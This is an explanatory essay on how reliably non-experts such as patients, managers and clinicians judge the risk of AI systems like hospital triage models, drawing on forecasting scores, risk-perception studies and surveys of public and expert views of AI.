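# How reliable are non-experts' judgments of AI system risk?

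## Risk, reliability and the people asked to judge

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) often depend on a person to approve a whole system before deployment, or a single output before anyone acts on it. The recorded approval is usually called a sign-off. Very often the signer is a non-expert, meaning someone without specialist knowledge of how engineers build and test AI systems, even if they are expert in something else. How much protection a sign-off gives depends on how well these non-experts judge risk. Researchers have studied this with surveys, scored forecasts, experiments and the records of systems in use.

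A hospital manager might have to approve a triage model for the emergency department. The model reads a patient's symptoms and vital signs and proposes how urgently staff should see them. It can rate a case as less urgent than it is (under-triage) or more urgent (over-triage), and *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* describes the harms of both errors. Under-triage delays treatment for seriously ill people and can contribute to avoidable deaths. Over-triage uses up staff and beds and worsens crowding for everyone else. Both are failure modes, meaning recurring ways in which an AI system or its use goes wrong.

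Before signing, the manager needs some idea of how likely these failures are and how bad they would be. Once the model is running, somebody also has to decide whether its output is wrong for a particular patient. That job falls mostly to nurses and doctors in a hospital, and to the patient with a consumer app.

Judging whether a system is reliable can be much harder than it looks. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, researchers gave 60 clinician-written cases to the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, varying the conditions to get 960 responses. That early version under-triaged 52% of the emergencies. It recommended evaluation within 24 to 48 hours for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, but handled stroke and anaphylaxis correctly. A layperson who tested it only on well-known emergencies would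 have concluded that it was reliable.

### What counts as risk

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) traces nearly the same wording to ISO/IEC Guide 51, the root of many product-safety standards. It also gives an older definition from Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 described risk as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Including the scenario is useful for a signer, because a manager who has never heard of under-triage can't estimate its probability.

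Failure and harm are also different events. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems together with the controls around them, builds on a formula from Srivastava and Sah that splits the expected loss into three factors:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of that harm

Suppose the triage model under-triages 2% of patients, nurses catch 90% of those errors, and every error they miss does harm. Then the model harms 2 patients in 1,000. If the nurses catch only half of the errors, the same model harms 10 in 1,000. The manager's estimate therefore has to cover the staff as well as the software, which is why *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) lists the chance of detecting an error in time alongside its probability and severity. The formula leaves out harm that occurs without any failure, either through misuse or when a system works as its makers intended.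 *R-BED* treats that harm separately.

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that the probability of harm is ambiguous unless the event is specified. Suppose a model harms one patient in 10,000 and the department using it sees 100 patients a day. The chance of harm is 0.01% for each patient, but the chance of at least one harm during the year is about 97%. Two managers who agree about the risk could each write a different one of these numbers on the same form. If a survey asks how likely an AI system is to cause harm without specifying the unit, the disagreement it records may not be real.

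Combining probability and severity is also difficult. The usual method multiplies them and adds up the results, which can give a rare disaster the same score as a common, minor harm. For example, a harm of size 1 with a 10% chance and a harm of size 10,000 with a 0.001% chance both come to 0.1. Gasiola and colleagues argue that under the AI Act, severity in effect comes first and probability only afterwards. They also doubt that one unit can measure every harm, since money suits property damage but is a poor measure of lost freedom of expression, and they suggest ranking severities instead. Severity rankings are harder to study than probability estimates, which can eventually be checked against outcomes, because the rankings partly reflect what people value.

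### Laypeople, managers and domain professionals

"Non-expert" covers at least three groups, and a finding about one of them need not hold for the others.

Laypeople, such as patients using a symptom app and most volunteers in online experiments, have no training in AI or in the task. They generally see one output at a time and have little to check it against.

Managers and officials include hospital executives, board members, agency heads, and ministers. They approve whole systems more often than individual outputs. Most of what they know about a system comes from summaries written by vendors or their own staff, and they may never watch it handle a case.

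Domain professionals, such as doctors, judges and officers, know the task but are not experts in AI. A radiologist can see that a model has misread a scan without knowing how often it misreads scans from another hospital's machines. A manager might know that error rate but be unable to read a scan.

People move between the groups, as when a surgeon becomes a medical director. More confusingly, the same profession can count as expert in one study and non-expert in another. Evaluations of triage tools commonly treat a nurse's or doctor's decision as the correct answer, although nurses and doctors are among the people whose judgment of AI is in doubt.

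### Scoring a probability

Good probability estimates have two properties, calibration and discrimination. Estimates are well calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, if a manager gives each of a group of systems a 10% chance of failure, about one in ten should fail. Discrimination is the ability to give higher failure probabilities to the systems that do fail than to those that don't.

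The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, reflects both. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for no failure), so lower scores are better.

In a hypothetical group of 100 deployed systems, 10 fail. An optimistic manager gives each system a 2% chance of failure. The squared error is 0.98² = 0.9604 for each failure and 0.02² = 0.0004 for each success, which averages 0.0964. A colleague who knows the overall failure rate gives every system a 10% chance and averages 0.09. A third person has found a warning sign that 20 of the systems show, and gives those a 40% chance and the other 80 a 2.5% chance. Eight of the 20 fail and two of the 80, so the estimates match the failure rates in both groups, and the average falls to 0.0675.

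*Calibration in Context* (2026) explains the differences with a formula in which the score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Uncertainty is the score anyone would get by giving the overall rate for every case. Here it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

| Estimates | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for every system | 0.0064 | 0 | 0.0964 |
| 10% for every system | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 |
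| 40% for 20 systems, 2.5% for 80 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0675 |

The manager who says 10% for every system is perfectly calibrated but can't help decide which systems to refuse. Using the warning sign, a hospital could refuse 20 systems and avoid eight of the ten failures, but it would also reject 12 systems that would have worked. Discrimination is therefore arguably the more valuable skill for sign-off, though a board setting aside money for accidents would care more about calibration.

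Brier score formulas that sum over both outcomes, including the one in *Calibration in Context*, would double every figure above. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) warns against comparing scores across datasets and against taking a low score as proof of calibration. If only one system in 100 fails, a manager who puts the risk at 0% for every system, without learning anything about any of them, scores 0.01, far better than anybody in the table.

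Many safeguards exist to stop rare failures, but an overall accuracy score can hide how well someone predicts them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 100 questions, half of them toss-ups and half about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who calls every rare event correctly and guesses on the toss-ups scores about 0.125, where lower is better. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good on the toss-ups gets a better score, about 0.1.

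Real AI products behave the same way. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by August 2024, and found recalls for 43 of them, or 4.8%. The rate was 2.6% among devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% among those without one and 7.2% where the information was missing. Checking for a study is something any manager could do, and the threefold difference looks like a good warning sign. Yet on these counts, a manager who used it perfectly would improve on the flat 4.8% only from 0.0454 to 0.0447. (The sign may also be weaker than it looks. When Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features of the devices, the estimates for clinical studies became quite uncertain.)

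### Trusting and rejecting a single output

The person at the triage desk rarely states a probability. They either accept or reject the model's advice, and they can err by accepting wrong advice or rejecting correct advice.

Automation bias is relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong automated advice, as when someone with a cold calls the out-of-hours doctor because an app says to. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the automation raised no alarm. For example, a nurse leaves a deteriorating patient in the waiting room because a model hasn't flagged them.

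A small Dutch result shows how hard it is to infer automation bias from such errors. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review by Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), reports that a smartphone app gave 10 of 126 users more urgent advice than a telephone nurse did, and that 60% of those 10 meant to follow it. That is about six people, and the figure covers only what they intended to do. Following the app may also have been sensible, since it agreed with the nurse 81% of the time and a patient with nothing better to go on does reasonably well by trusting it, even though it is sometimes wrong. To show automation bias, researchers need to know how accurate the advice was and how well people would have done without it.

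Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault of rejecting automated advice that is better than one's own judgment. A 2025 study by Nover and colleagues, summarised by the medical reference service epocrates, compared triage nurses with a machine-learning model at predicting which emergency patients the hospital would admit. The model was right 85.4% of the time and the nurses 81.6%, and combining the two did no better than the model alone. A nurse who knew those figures and still kept to her own forecast whenever the two differed would be showing algorithm aversion, and would make roughly 38 more wrong predictions per 1,000 patients than the model.

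How often people accept a system's advice is a poor measure of how well they judge it unless the cases where the advice was right are separated from those where it was wrong. For example, a nurse who never overrides a model that is always right has made no mistake.

### Experts and outcomes as yardsticks

All of this assumes that somebody knows the right answer. Studies take either experts' judgments or actual outcomes as that answer, and compare the judgments of non-experts, or of the AI system itself, with it.

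Checking agreement with experts is quick and often the only option. Alamoudi and colleagues found four studies of triage tools, three of which used a nurse's or physician's decision as the reference. Under-triage rates ranged from 2% to 17.2%, partly because the studies defined it differently. The study with the lowest rate counted only missed urgent cases with potential for harm. The study with the highest rate also reported that 97.6% of its tool's recommendations were safe, although only 53.7% matched the nurse's exact category. It counted some advice as safe even though it was less cautious than the nurse's. All four tools followed fixed rules or decision trees, so these numbers don't apply to machine-learning models, though studies of those models surely face the same difficulty with definitions.

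Outcome data can also be hard to interpret. In the fourth study, 53% of the patients whom the tool classed as emergencies did not go to an emergency department within 48 hours. The tool may have been too cautious, or sick people may have stayed at home against good advice, and the attendance record can't show which. Recalls are also an imperfect measure, because a faulty model may never be recalled and a recall may concern a label rather than the model. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) counted recalls for 60 of 950 AI devices, or 6.3%, while Ren and colleagues found 4.8% for a very similar group. Lee, Kramer and colleagues also found that 43.4% of the recall events came within a year of the device's clearance, so the answer to the manager's question depends on how long the hospital has had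 the device.

Still, recall counts at least have a denominator, so they give a base rate, the share of comparable cases in which the event happens. A sensible estimate starts from the base rate, but for many AI failures nobody has one. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that US crash reports for self-driving cars don't adjust for miles driven, so a company that drives more will tend to report more crashes however safe its cars are. For AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) reports that its counts depend on who publishes incidents, and that a single research site supplies the largest block of them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes systematic data on AI-enabled scams, fraud and blackmail as limited too, though individual cases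 are well documented.

Without a base rate, a study has to compare lay estimates with those of experts, who may disagree widely. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites a comparison of two groups' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. The sceptical group put it at 0.1% and the concerned group at 25%, a 250-fold difference. A layperson's answer of 3% would be 30 times the sceptical group's estimate but about an eighth of the concerned group's, so judging its accuracy would mean choosing between the two groups.

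Lohn's explanation is that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might estimate the probability of rolling a star as 1/3. Only one of the six sides is known to have a star, which gives 1/6, a value Lohn calls Belief. As many as four sides could have one, since only two are known to be blank, which gives 4/6, or Plausibility. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 is ignorance, and it closes only when someone sees the other three sides.

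The same arithmetic can explain part of the experts' disagreement. In Lohn's scheme, an expert divides a total of 1 among certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance, and the probability of catastrophe is C/(C + N). A sceptic with C = 0.0005 and N = 0.4995 arrives at 0.1%. A worried expert with the same C but N = 0.0015 arrives at 25%. They would agree on the evidence for catastrophe but differ on how much evidence there is against it. Nobody knows whether the real groups are like this, because the studies didn't ask, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest they also differ somewhat on C.

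Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the harm will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Lohn acknowledges that the answers may be no more accurate than probabilities, which analysts have had more practice giving. The brief is also about catastrophes, where ignorance dominates. The hospital manager has somewhat more to go on, since there are recall rates for AI devices in general and error rates for a few older triage tools. But there is no record of how a new model performs in this particular department until it is used on patients there.

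## Why lay and expert judgments of risk differ

Much of what researchers know about lay estimates of risk comes from studies of hazards older than AI, such as tornadoes, asthma and car crashes. Governments count the deaths from these hazards, so researchers can compare people's estimates with the recorded number. Researchers now survey laypeople and experts with similar questions about AI, but most of the answers can't be checked against a count.

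### Estimating how often things kill

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues made 106 pairs from 41 causes of death in the United States. They asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, which cause in each pair was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely.

The students correctly chose the more common cause of death 71% of the time, and the League members 77%. Both groups were usually right when one cause was at least twice as common as the other, and often wrong when the gap was smaller. Results on some pairs were worse than chance. Stroke killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students chose stroke. Both groups' estimates of how much more common one cause was than the other were much less accurate than their choices. The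 median student was off by a factor of about 22, and the median League member by a factor of about 18.

In another experiment, 74 students directly estimated the number of deaths a year. The researchers told some of them that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year and told the rest that electrocution killed 1,000. The averages below are geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme answers.

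| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Estimate by the group told about vehicle deaths | Estimate by the group told about electrocutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

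Both groups overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. The first group switched from overestimating to underestimating at about 800 deaths a year, and the second at roughly 250. *Dead Reckoning* (Hakes and Viscusi, 2004) found the same pattern among almost 500 people, with the switch at 1,500 deaths. Better-educated people in that study had more accurate beliefs.

The estimates put the causes of death in largely the right order, and on a logarithmic scale their correlation with the true figures was about 0.9. That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because the causes ranged from one death a year to more than a million, and anyone who knows that cancer kills more people than botulism will do fairly well. A hospital manager could likewise rank two failure modes correctly and be wrong by a factor of ten about each. The starting figure also affected the estimates,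 and the students who had heard the larger number gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. A failure rate printed on a vendor's summary may well affect a manager's estimates in the same way.

Lichtenstein and colleagues' main explanation was availability, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's idea that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Vivid or well-publicised examples come to mind easily. The local newspaper reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicides were more common. People also tended to give higher estimates for causes of death that appeared often in the newspaper than for other causes of similar frequency, with a correlation of nearly 0.6.

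The availability explanation has not held up very well. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, point out that nobody had tested specific predictions from it. They also offer a simpler account of why people overestimate low frequencies and underestimate high ones. If people's knowledge of frequencies is roughly right but noisy, their estimates will tend to be closer to the middle of the range than the true figures are. In their tests, this account fitted people's answers about as well as a version of availability in which people count deaths among their own family, friends and acquaintances.

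Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the original data together with German and Swiss replications. The media overreported dramatic causes of death in all three countries, but only the original American students reliably overestimated them. The combined data favoured no difference in bias between dramatic and undramatic causes. Pachur suggests that people rely more on what has happened to those they know than on the news. The analysis compared rankings, so it could have missed errors in the size of people's estimates. The tendency to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones seems well supported, but the evidence that news coverage distorts lay estimates seems much weaker than textbooks suggest. People may therefore misjudge AI failures more because they know nobody who has experienced one than because of news coverage.

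Telling people about these errors did not help. Lichtenstein and colleagues showed students 19 pairs that earlier students had badly misjudged, along with the earlier answers, and asked them to improve on those answers. Students who had read an explanation of the bias got closer to the truth on about 54% of their new answers, compared with 52% for those who hadn't. Hertwig and colleagues found that paying people for accuracy made no difference either.

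### What people mean by risk

Someone who calls a technology risky may not be estimating deaths. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein studied this in *Rating the Risks* (1979), using what became known as the psychometric approach. Researchers ask people to rate many hazards on numerical scales, then look for the features of a hazard that predict its rating.

Three lay groups and a group of experts rated the risk of 30 activities and technologies, giving the least risky a 10 and rating the others relative to it. Two of the lay groups, League of Women Voters members and students, put nuclear power first. The experts rated it much lower, and rated X-rays, surgery and swimming higher than the laypeople did. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) reports that the correlation between the ratings and annual deaths was 0.92 for the experts and between 0.50 and 0.62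 for the lay groups.

Everyone also rated the hazards on nine qualities, such as whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it and how much they dread it. League members' and students' risk ratings could be predicted almost perfectly from their ratings of dread and of the chance that a mishap would be fatal, together with their own estimates of deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one. The experts' risk ratings had no relation to any of the nine qualities, even though the experts described the hazards much as the laypeople did. They agreed that nuclear power was dreaded and hard to control, but didn't count that as part of its risk.

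The nine qualities overlapped so much that two underlying factors could represent them. In later work with more hazards, Slovic called the main two factors "dread risk" and "unknown risk". Unknown risk covers hazards that are new, unfamiliar or slow to show their effects. Dread risk predicted lay ratings better than unknown risk did.

In a 1987 article in *Science*, Slovic concluded that the public's idea of risk is richer than the experts'. People can reasonably care whether those exposed agreed to the risk, whether they can do anything about it, and whether it could kill thousands at once, and a death count leaves out all of these. On this view, a patient isn't mistaken to rate a hidden triage model as riskier than a questionnaire with the same error rate.

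In a 2002 review of Slovic's work, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepted that some of these concerns are legitimate, but argued that ordinary factual mistakes explain much of the gap between lay and expert judgments, and that governments should not base policy on mistakes. The answers about nuclear power give this some support, because beliefs about the number of deaths are factual, whatever values lie behind them. *Rating the Risks* reports that almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were a disastrous one, and more than a quarter expected 100,000. The official Reactor Safety Study estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in a given year.

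The official figure was not a firm standard, though, because it covered only prompt deaths, and *Rating the Risks* describes such estimates as uncertain inferences about processes that nobody fully understands. Disaster potential also mattered little for most of the other 29 hazards, so errors about catastrophes can't explain the whole gap. A single risk rating combines judgments about deaths and acceptability, so separate questions about each would be needed to settle how much of the gap is error. A sign-off form with only a "high, medium or low" risk rating has the same defect.

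### Whether experts are more accurate

The experts' correlation of 0.92 helped establish the belief that experts judge risk more accurately than the public. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared the two groups and found little evidence for that belief.

Their criticism is strong. Only Slovic and colleagues had checked experts' and laypeople's risk estimates against actual deaths, and they had just 15 experts. Wright and colleagues note that those 15 are very unlikely to have been experts in mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans all at once. Slovic and colleagues had also asked people to judge "risk" and then scored the answers against deaths. If the laypeople took "risk" to include dread, they were scored as less accurate for answering a different question.

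Most of the other studies found that experts saw less risk than the public, but that doesn't mean the experts were right. The groups also often differed in more than expertise. In a Dutch study of the millennium bug, for example, 93% of the experts were men, compared with 63% of the laypeople, and the experts were much better educated. Sex and education both affect risk ratings.

In *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) asked life insurance underwriters and students about deaths from various hazards. The underwriters did slightly better on several measures, but the students were no worse at directly estimating how many people die. Both groups ranked the hazards well, but they overestimated the chance of dying from them and underestimated the difference in risk between common and rare causes.

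*Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) found a clearer advantage for experts. In the study, 36 experienced Turkish military helicopter pilots and 28 trainees rated the risk of 13 kinds of incident. All were men from the same academy, which removed most of the differences between groups that Rowe and Wright had criticized, apart from age. The pilots' ratings correlated on average at 0.29 with how often the incidents happened, and the trainees' at −0.04. Experience helped, but 0.29 is still low, partly because experts, like lay people, can mean more than frequency by "risk". The pilots also gave higher ratings to incidents they thought more likely to injure or kill.

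Wright and colleagues attribute the mixed results to differences in how easily experts can learn from their work. American weather forecasters, who make forecasts constantly and soon find out whether it rained, give good probabilities. An underwriter might have to wait 20 years to discover that a policy was a mistake, and trainee underwriters are marked on how well they agree with senior colleagues. Exposure alone isn't enough, since blackjack dealers who saw thousands of hands a week judged the frequency of certain hands no better than laypeople did.

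Feedback can also mislead. Wright and colleagues repeat an example about a waiter who gives poor service to customers who look stingy, gets poor tips from them, and takes this as proof of good judgment. Managers who decide whether to sign off on a system have a similar problem. They never learn whether a system they refused would have failed, and they may wait years for a rare failure in one they approved, and then see only one case.

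The helicopter pilots had better information than their own experience, because a committee investigated every accident and its report went to all units for discussion. Thomson and colleagues think this process can make up for the rarity of accidents, particularly where the underlying risk stays stable for years. It is less clear that it would work for AI products, because an update can suddenly change the error rate.

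AI specialists may still be better judges of AI than laypeople, but their advantage has to be demonstrated for each kind of judgment. It is likely to be smallest for rare failures of new systems.

### Learning from use

People judge frequencies much better for things they encounter every day. Lichtenstein and colleagues had another 111 students compare how often the two words in each of a series of pairs appear in written English. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with the true ratios, against 0.69 for the students who judged causes of death. But even a nurse who uses a triage model on every shift may never see it fail if failures are rare, and so may have little experience from which to estimate how often it does.

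Suppose the model fails once in 500 uses, at random. The chance of 100 uses in a row without a failure is 0.998¹⁰⁰, so about 82% of people who use the model 100 times will see no failures. The other 18% will see at least one, so their observed failure rate will be at least 1%, which is five times the true rate. The average observed rate across all these users is correct, but no individual user's observed rate is close to it.

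A clean record does rule out high failure rates. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time, set

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

and take logarithms, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* uses without a failure. After 100 clean uses, the bound is about 3%, 15 times the model's true rate of one in 500. Ruling out a rate higher than one in 500 takes about 1,500 clean uses. A nurse who sees ten patients a shift would need 150 shifts to reach that number, but a department that sees 100 patients a day would need only 15 days.

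Pooling reports helps a great deal. If ten nurses each use the model 100 times, there is an 86% chance that at least one sees a failure, although most of the ten will probably see none. A manager who asks only one nurse how well the model works will usually hear that it is fine.

The rule holds only if users notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Users can easily miss under-triage when the patient falls ill after going home. The rule also requires future cases to resemble past ones. No number of successful stroke cases would have revealed ChatGPT Health's trouble with diabetic ketoacidosis.

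Even an official record can be too short to show how common a rare hazard is. The percentages of helicopter incidents that Thomson and colleagues used are consistent with a total of 81 incidents, none of them birdstrikes or lightning strikes. By the rule of three, birdstrikes could still make up as much as 3.7% of incidents in the long run, which is the recorded share for tail rotor shaft breakages. The trainees rated birdstrikes as riskier than the pilots did, and it is hard to be sure from these data that the trainees were wrong.

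Psychologists have found that people act on small samples. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev compared students who read the odds of two gambles with students who learned them by pressing buttons and watching the outcomes. One problem offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. Most of those who read the odds took the certain loss, while most of those who learned by sampling took the gamble. The samplers typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in total. Someone who tries the risky button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the 32-point loss.

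In research on decisions from experience, people tend to give rare events less weight than they deserve. People who read the odds instead tend to give small probabilities too much weight, which helps explain why they buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Small samples account for much of the difference, though researchers still argue about how much remains when the samples are representative.

This is compatible with the 1978 study, where people overestimated rare causes of death, because the tasks differ. The students in that study already knew that each hazard could kill, and they had to write down a number for how often it did. A user of a triage app may never have heard of the failure in question, and nobody asks them to estimate its frequency. The same person would probably overestimate a rare failure listed on a form and ignore it when using the app.

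### Likelihood, severity and single errors

Non-experts, then, should be fairly good at judging which of two familiar failures is more common, at least when the difference is large. Their percentage estimates are much less reliable. These will tend to be too high for rare failures that someone has described to them, and too low for failures they could know about only from their own use. Experts who get no feedback should make similar errors. Experiments in which people watch an AI system make mistakes test this more directly.

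Surveys should ask how severe a harm is separately from how often it happens. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that people confuse how deadly something is with how common it is, and had 31 students rate the chance that each condition would kill someone who had it. These ratings had almost no correlation with the errors in people's direct estimates of how common each cause of death was (0.04 and 0.08). So people may well be able to distinguish severity from frequency if they are asked about each separately. The underwriters and students both exaggerated how often the conditions kill those who have them, but ranked the conditions about right, and the underwriters were better at judging how many times deadlier one was than another. A doctor should likewise be able to say which triage error would do more harm, even with little idea of how often the model makes either one. How much weight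 to give dread or lack of consent is partly a matter of values, and AI specialists have no special authority on values.

Participants in these studies estimated how often people die of asthma. None had to judge whether a particular patient's diagnosis was wrong, which is a different skill. To catch the one error in 500, a nurse needs evidence about the patient that the model missed or misread.

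## Surveys and forecasts of AI harm

Researchers study lay views of AI risk in two main ways. Some use the psychometric approach, in which laypeople and AI specialists rate the same developments on scales. Others ask both groups for the probability of a precisely defined event, so that the forecasts can later be checked for accuracy. The results seem to conflict, because the public rates AI as riskier than specialists do but gives a lower probability of a serious AI accident.

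### Ratings of 71 possible developments

In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany or the Netherlands. Each person read 15 short statements, drawn at random from a list of 71, about what AI will do within ten years. They rated each development on six-point scales for how likely it was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative it was overall. The researchers converted the answers to a range from −100 to +100, so one step on the original scale equals 40 points.

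| Within ten years, AI... | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 | 30.7 | 42.3 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 | 18.1 | 43.9 | 57.2 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 66.7 | 13.0 | 62.3 | 38.2 |
| is misused by criminals | 90.5 | 67.7 | 77.8 | 68.4 |
| decides on medical treatments | 47.4 | 29.7 | 12.8 | 45.9 |
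| improves our health | 69.3 | 19.7 | −18.7 | 5.2 |
| Average of all 71 statements | 25.2 | 12.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

On average, the experts thought the developments were more likely but less risky than non-experts did. They also saw more benefit in them (15.3 versus −5.2) and were less negative overall (−4.0 versus −19.7). These gaps are modest, between a third and a half of one step on the scale.

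But the average is a poor guide to particular harms. The public thought it more likely than the experts did that AI would escape human control or destroy humanity. The experts thought it much more likely that AI would favour some groups of people over others, and they also rated this as riskier, while the public put its likelihood only slightly above the midpoint. Favouring some groups is the harm in the table closest to an ordinary failure mode, such as a hospital triage model that works less well for some patients than for others.

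Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so a single expert average could easily be 20 points too high or too low. The 54-point gap over favouring certain groups is too wide for chance to explain, but chance may explain the small difference in how risky experts and non-experts found criminal misuse.

Brauner and colleagues also worked out how each group traded risk against benefit, by predicting a person's average overall verdict from their average risk and benefit ratings. On a scale from −1 to +1, the results were roughly

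experts: verdict = −0.10 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit

public: verdict = −0.04 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

In their overall judgments, experts gave benefit about three times as much weight as risk, and the public gave it about twice as much. About three extra points of benefit would therefore offset a ten-point rise in an expert's risk rating, while a layperson would need about five.

It isn't clear that people were weighing AI's risks against its benefits. Members of the public who saw more risk in AI also tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64, compared with −0.30 among the experts. The two ratings accounted for 82% of the variation in the public's verdicts. Many people may have answered every question from one general feeling about AI. Such a feeling may be sensible, but it can't help anyone tell which of two systems is more likely to fail. Petrova (2026), in *Experts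 and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, a news report on the published version of the study, describes the answers as immediate emotional reactions rather than forecasts, and notes that they date from early 2023, when generative AI had just become front-page news.

The public rates the risk of apocalyptic scenarios relatively high, but these are not its main worry. People in the German survey rated criminal misuse much riskier than the destruction of humanity. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat made readers more afraid of catastrophe, but readers still worried more about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses.

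People may also judge the risk to society differently from the risk to themselves. In a Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 US adults, described in Communications of the ACM, 62% expected AI to have a major impact on workers over the next 20 years, but only 28% expected a major impact on themselves. Answers to a survey question about "risk" could reflect either view if the question doesn't specify who is at risk.

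### Which failures people think of

Rating how likely a given failure is doesn't test whether people can think of the failure themselves, which someone approving an AI system has to do. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) studied both tasks with 960 US adults in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. They wrote 24 scenarios, most of them about a fictional chatbot, with two for each of 12 failure modes. About half of the participants read only how someone was using the chatbot, for example to find recipes for a friend with a nut allergy, and described something that could go wrong. The others also read what did go wrong (the recipe included a cereal containing nuts) and rated how likely that or something similar was to happen in the real world.

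Experts in responsible AI don't always agree on what kind of failure a two-sentence scenario shows. Eight of them checked the 24 scenarios, with four looking at each one. At least three of the four accepted the intended failure mode in 21 scenarios, but in four scenarios most of the experts had initially picked another failure mode that also fitted.

When participants had to think of a failure themselves, 27.8% of the answers mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7% mentioned hallucination, where an AI system presents something false as fact. Hardly anyone mentioned how developers collect and use data, or their failure to explain what a model can't do. People mostly named errors that a user can see on the screen. This gap matters for sign-off because buyers often most need to ask about causes earlier in development. For example, a manager can't tell from a triage model's output that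 it was trained on records from a very different hospital.

The low counts reflect what came to mind, and people may have known more. Li and colleagues asked for "something" that could go wrong, so a person who could have listed five failures might have given only the most obvious one. Most scenarios also cast the participant as the user, which makes malicious use an unnatural answer, and few people gave it.

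The participants were also unusually familiar with generative AI. Some 93% used it and 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of US adults who had used ChatGPT in a Pew figure cited by Li and colleagues. A typical layperson has probably seen fewer hallucinations and might be less likely to mention them. The few non-users in the study brought up data collection more often than the users did, and it may be why some of them avoided the technology. Using a tool seems to teach people mainly about its visible errors.

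The failures that people named most often were not the ones they rated likeliest. The highest ratings went to failures in how people use AI. Everyone who read about students getting the chatbot to write their essays rated it very likely, but only one person gave that rating to the chatbot producing gibberish instead of a summary. (Only about 20 people read each version of each scenario.)

Participants rated physical harms as less likely than other kinds. They may have been right, since physical harms were also the rarest kind in an earlier analysis of publicly reported incidents. They may also have assumed that users take care when a mistake could be fatal. One participant had asked AI for recipes but said they wouldn't do so for a friend with an allergy. A nurse whose hospital has installed a triage model can't opt out like that, so a manager who makes the same assumption could be too confident.

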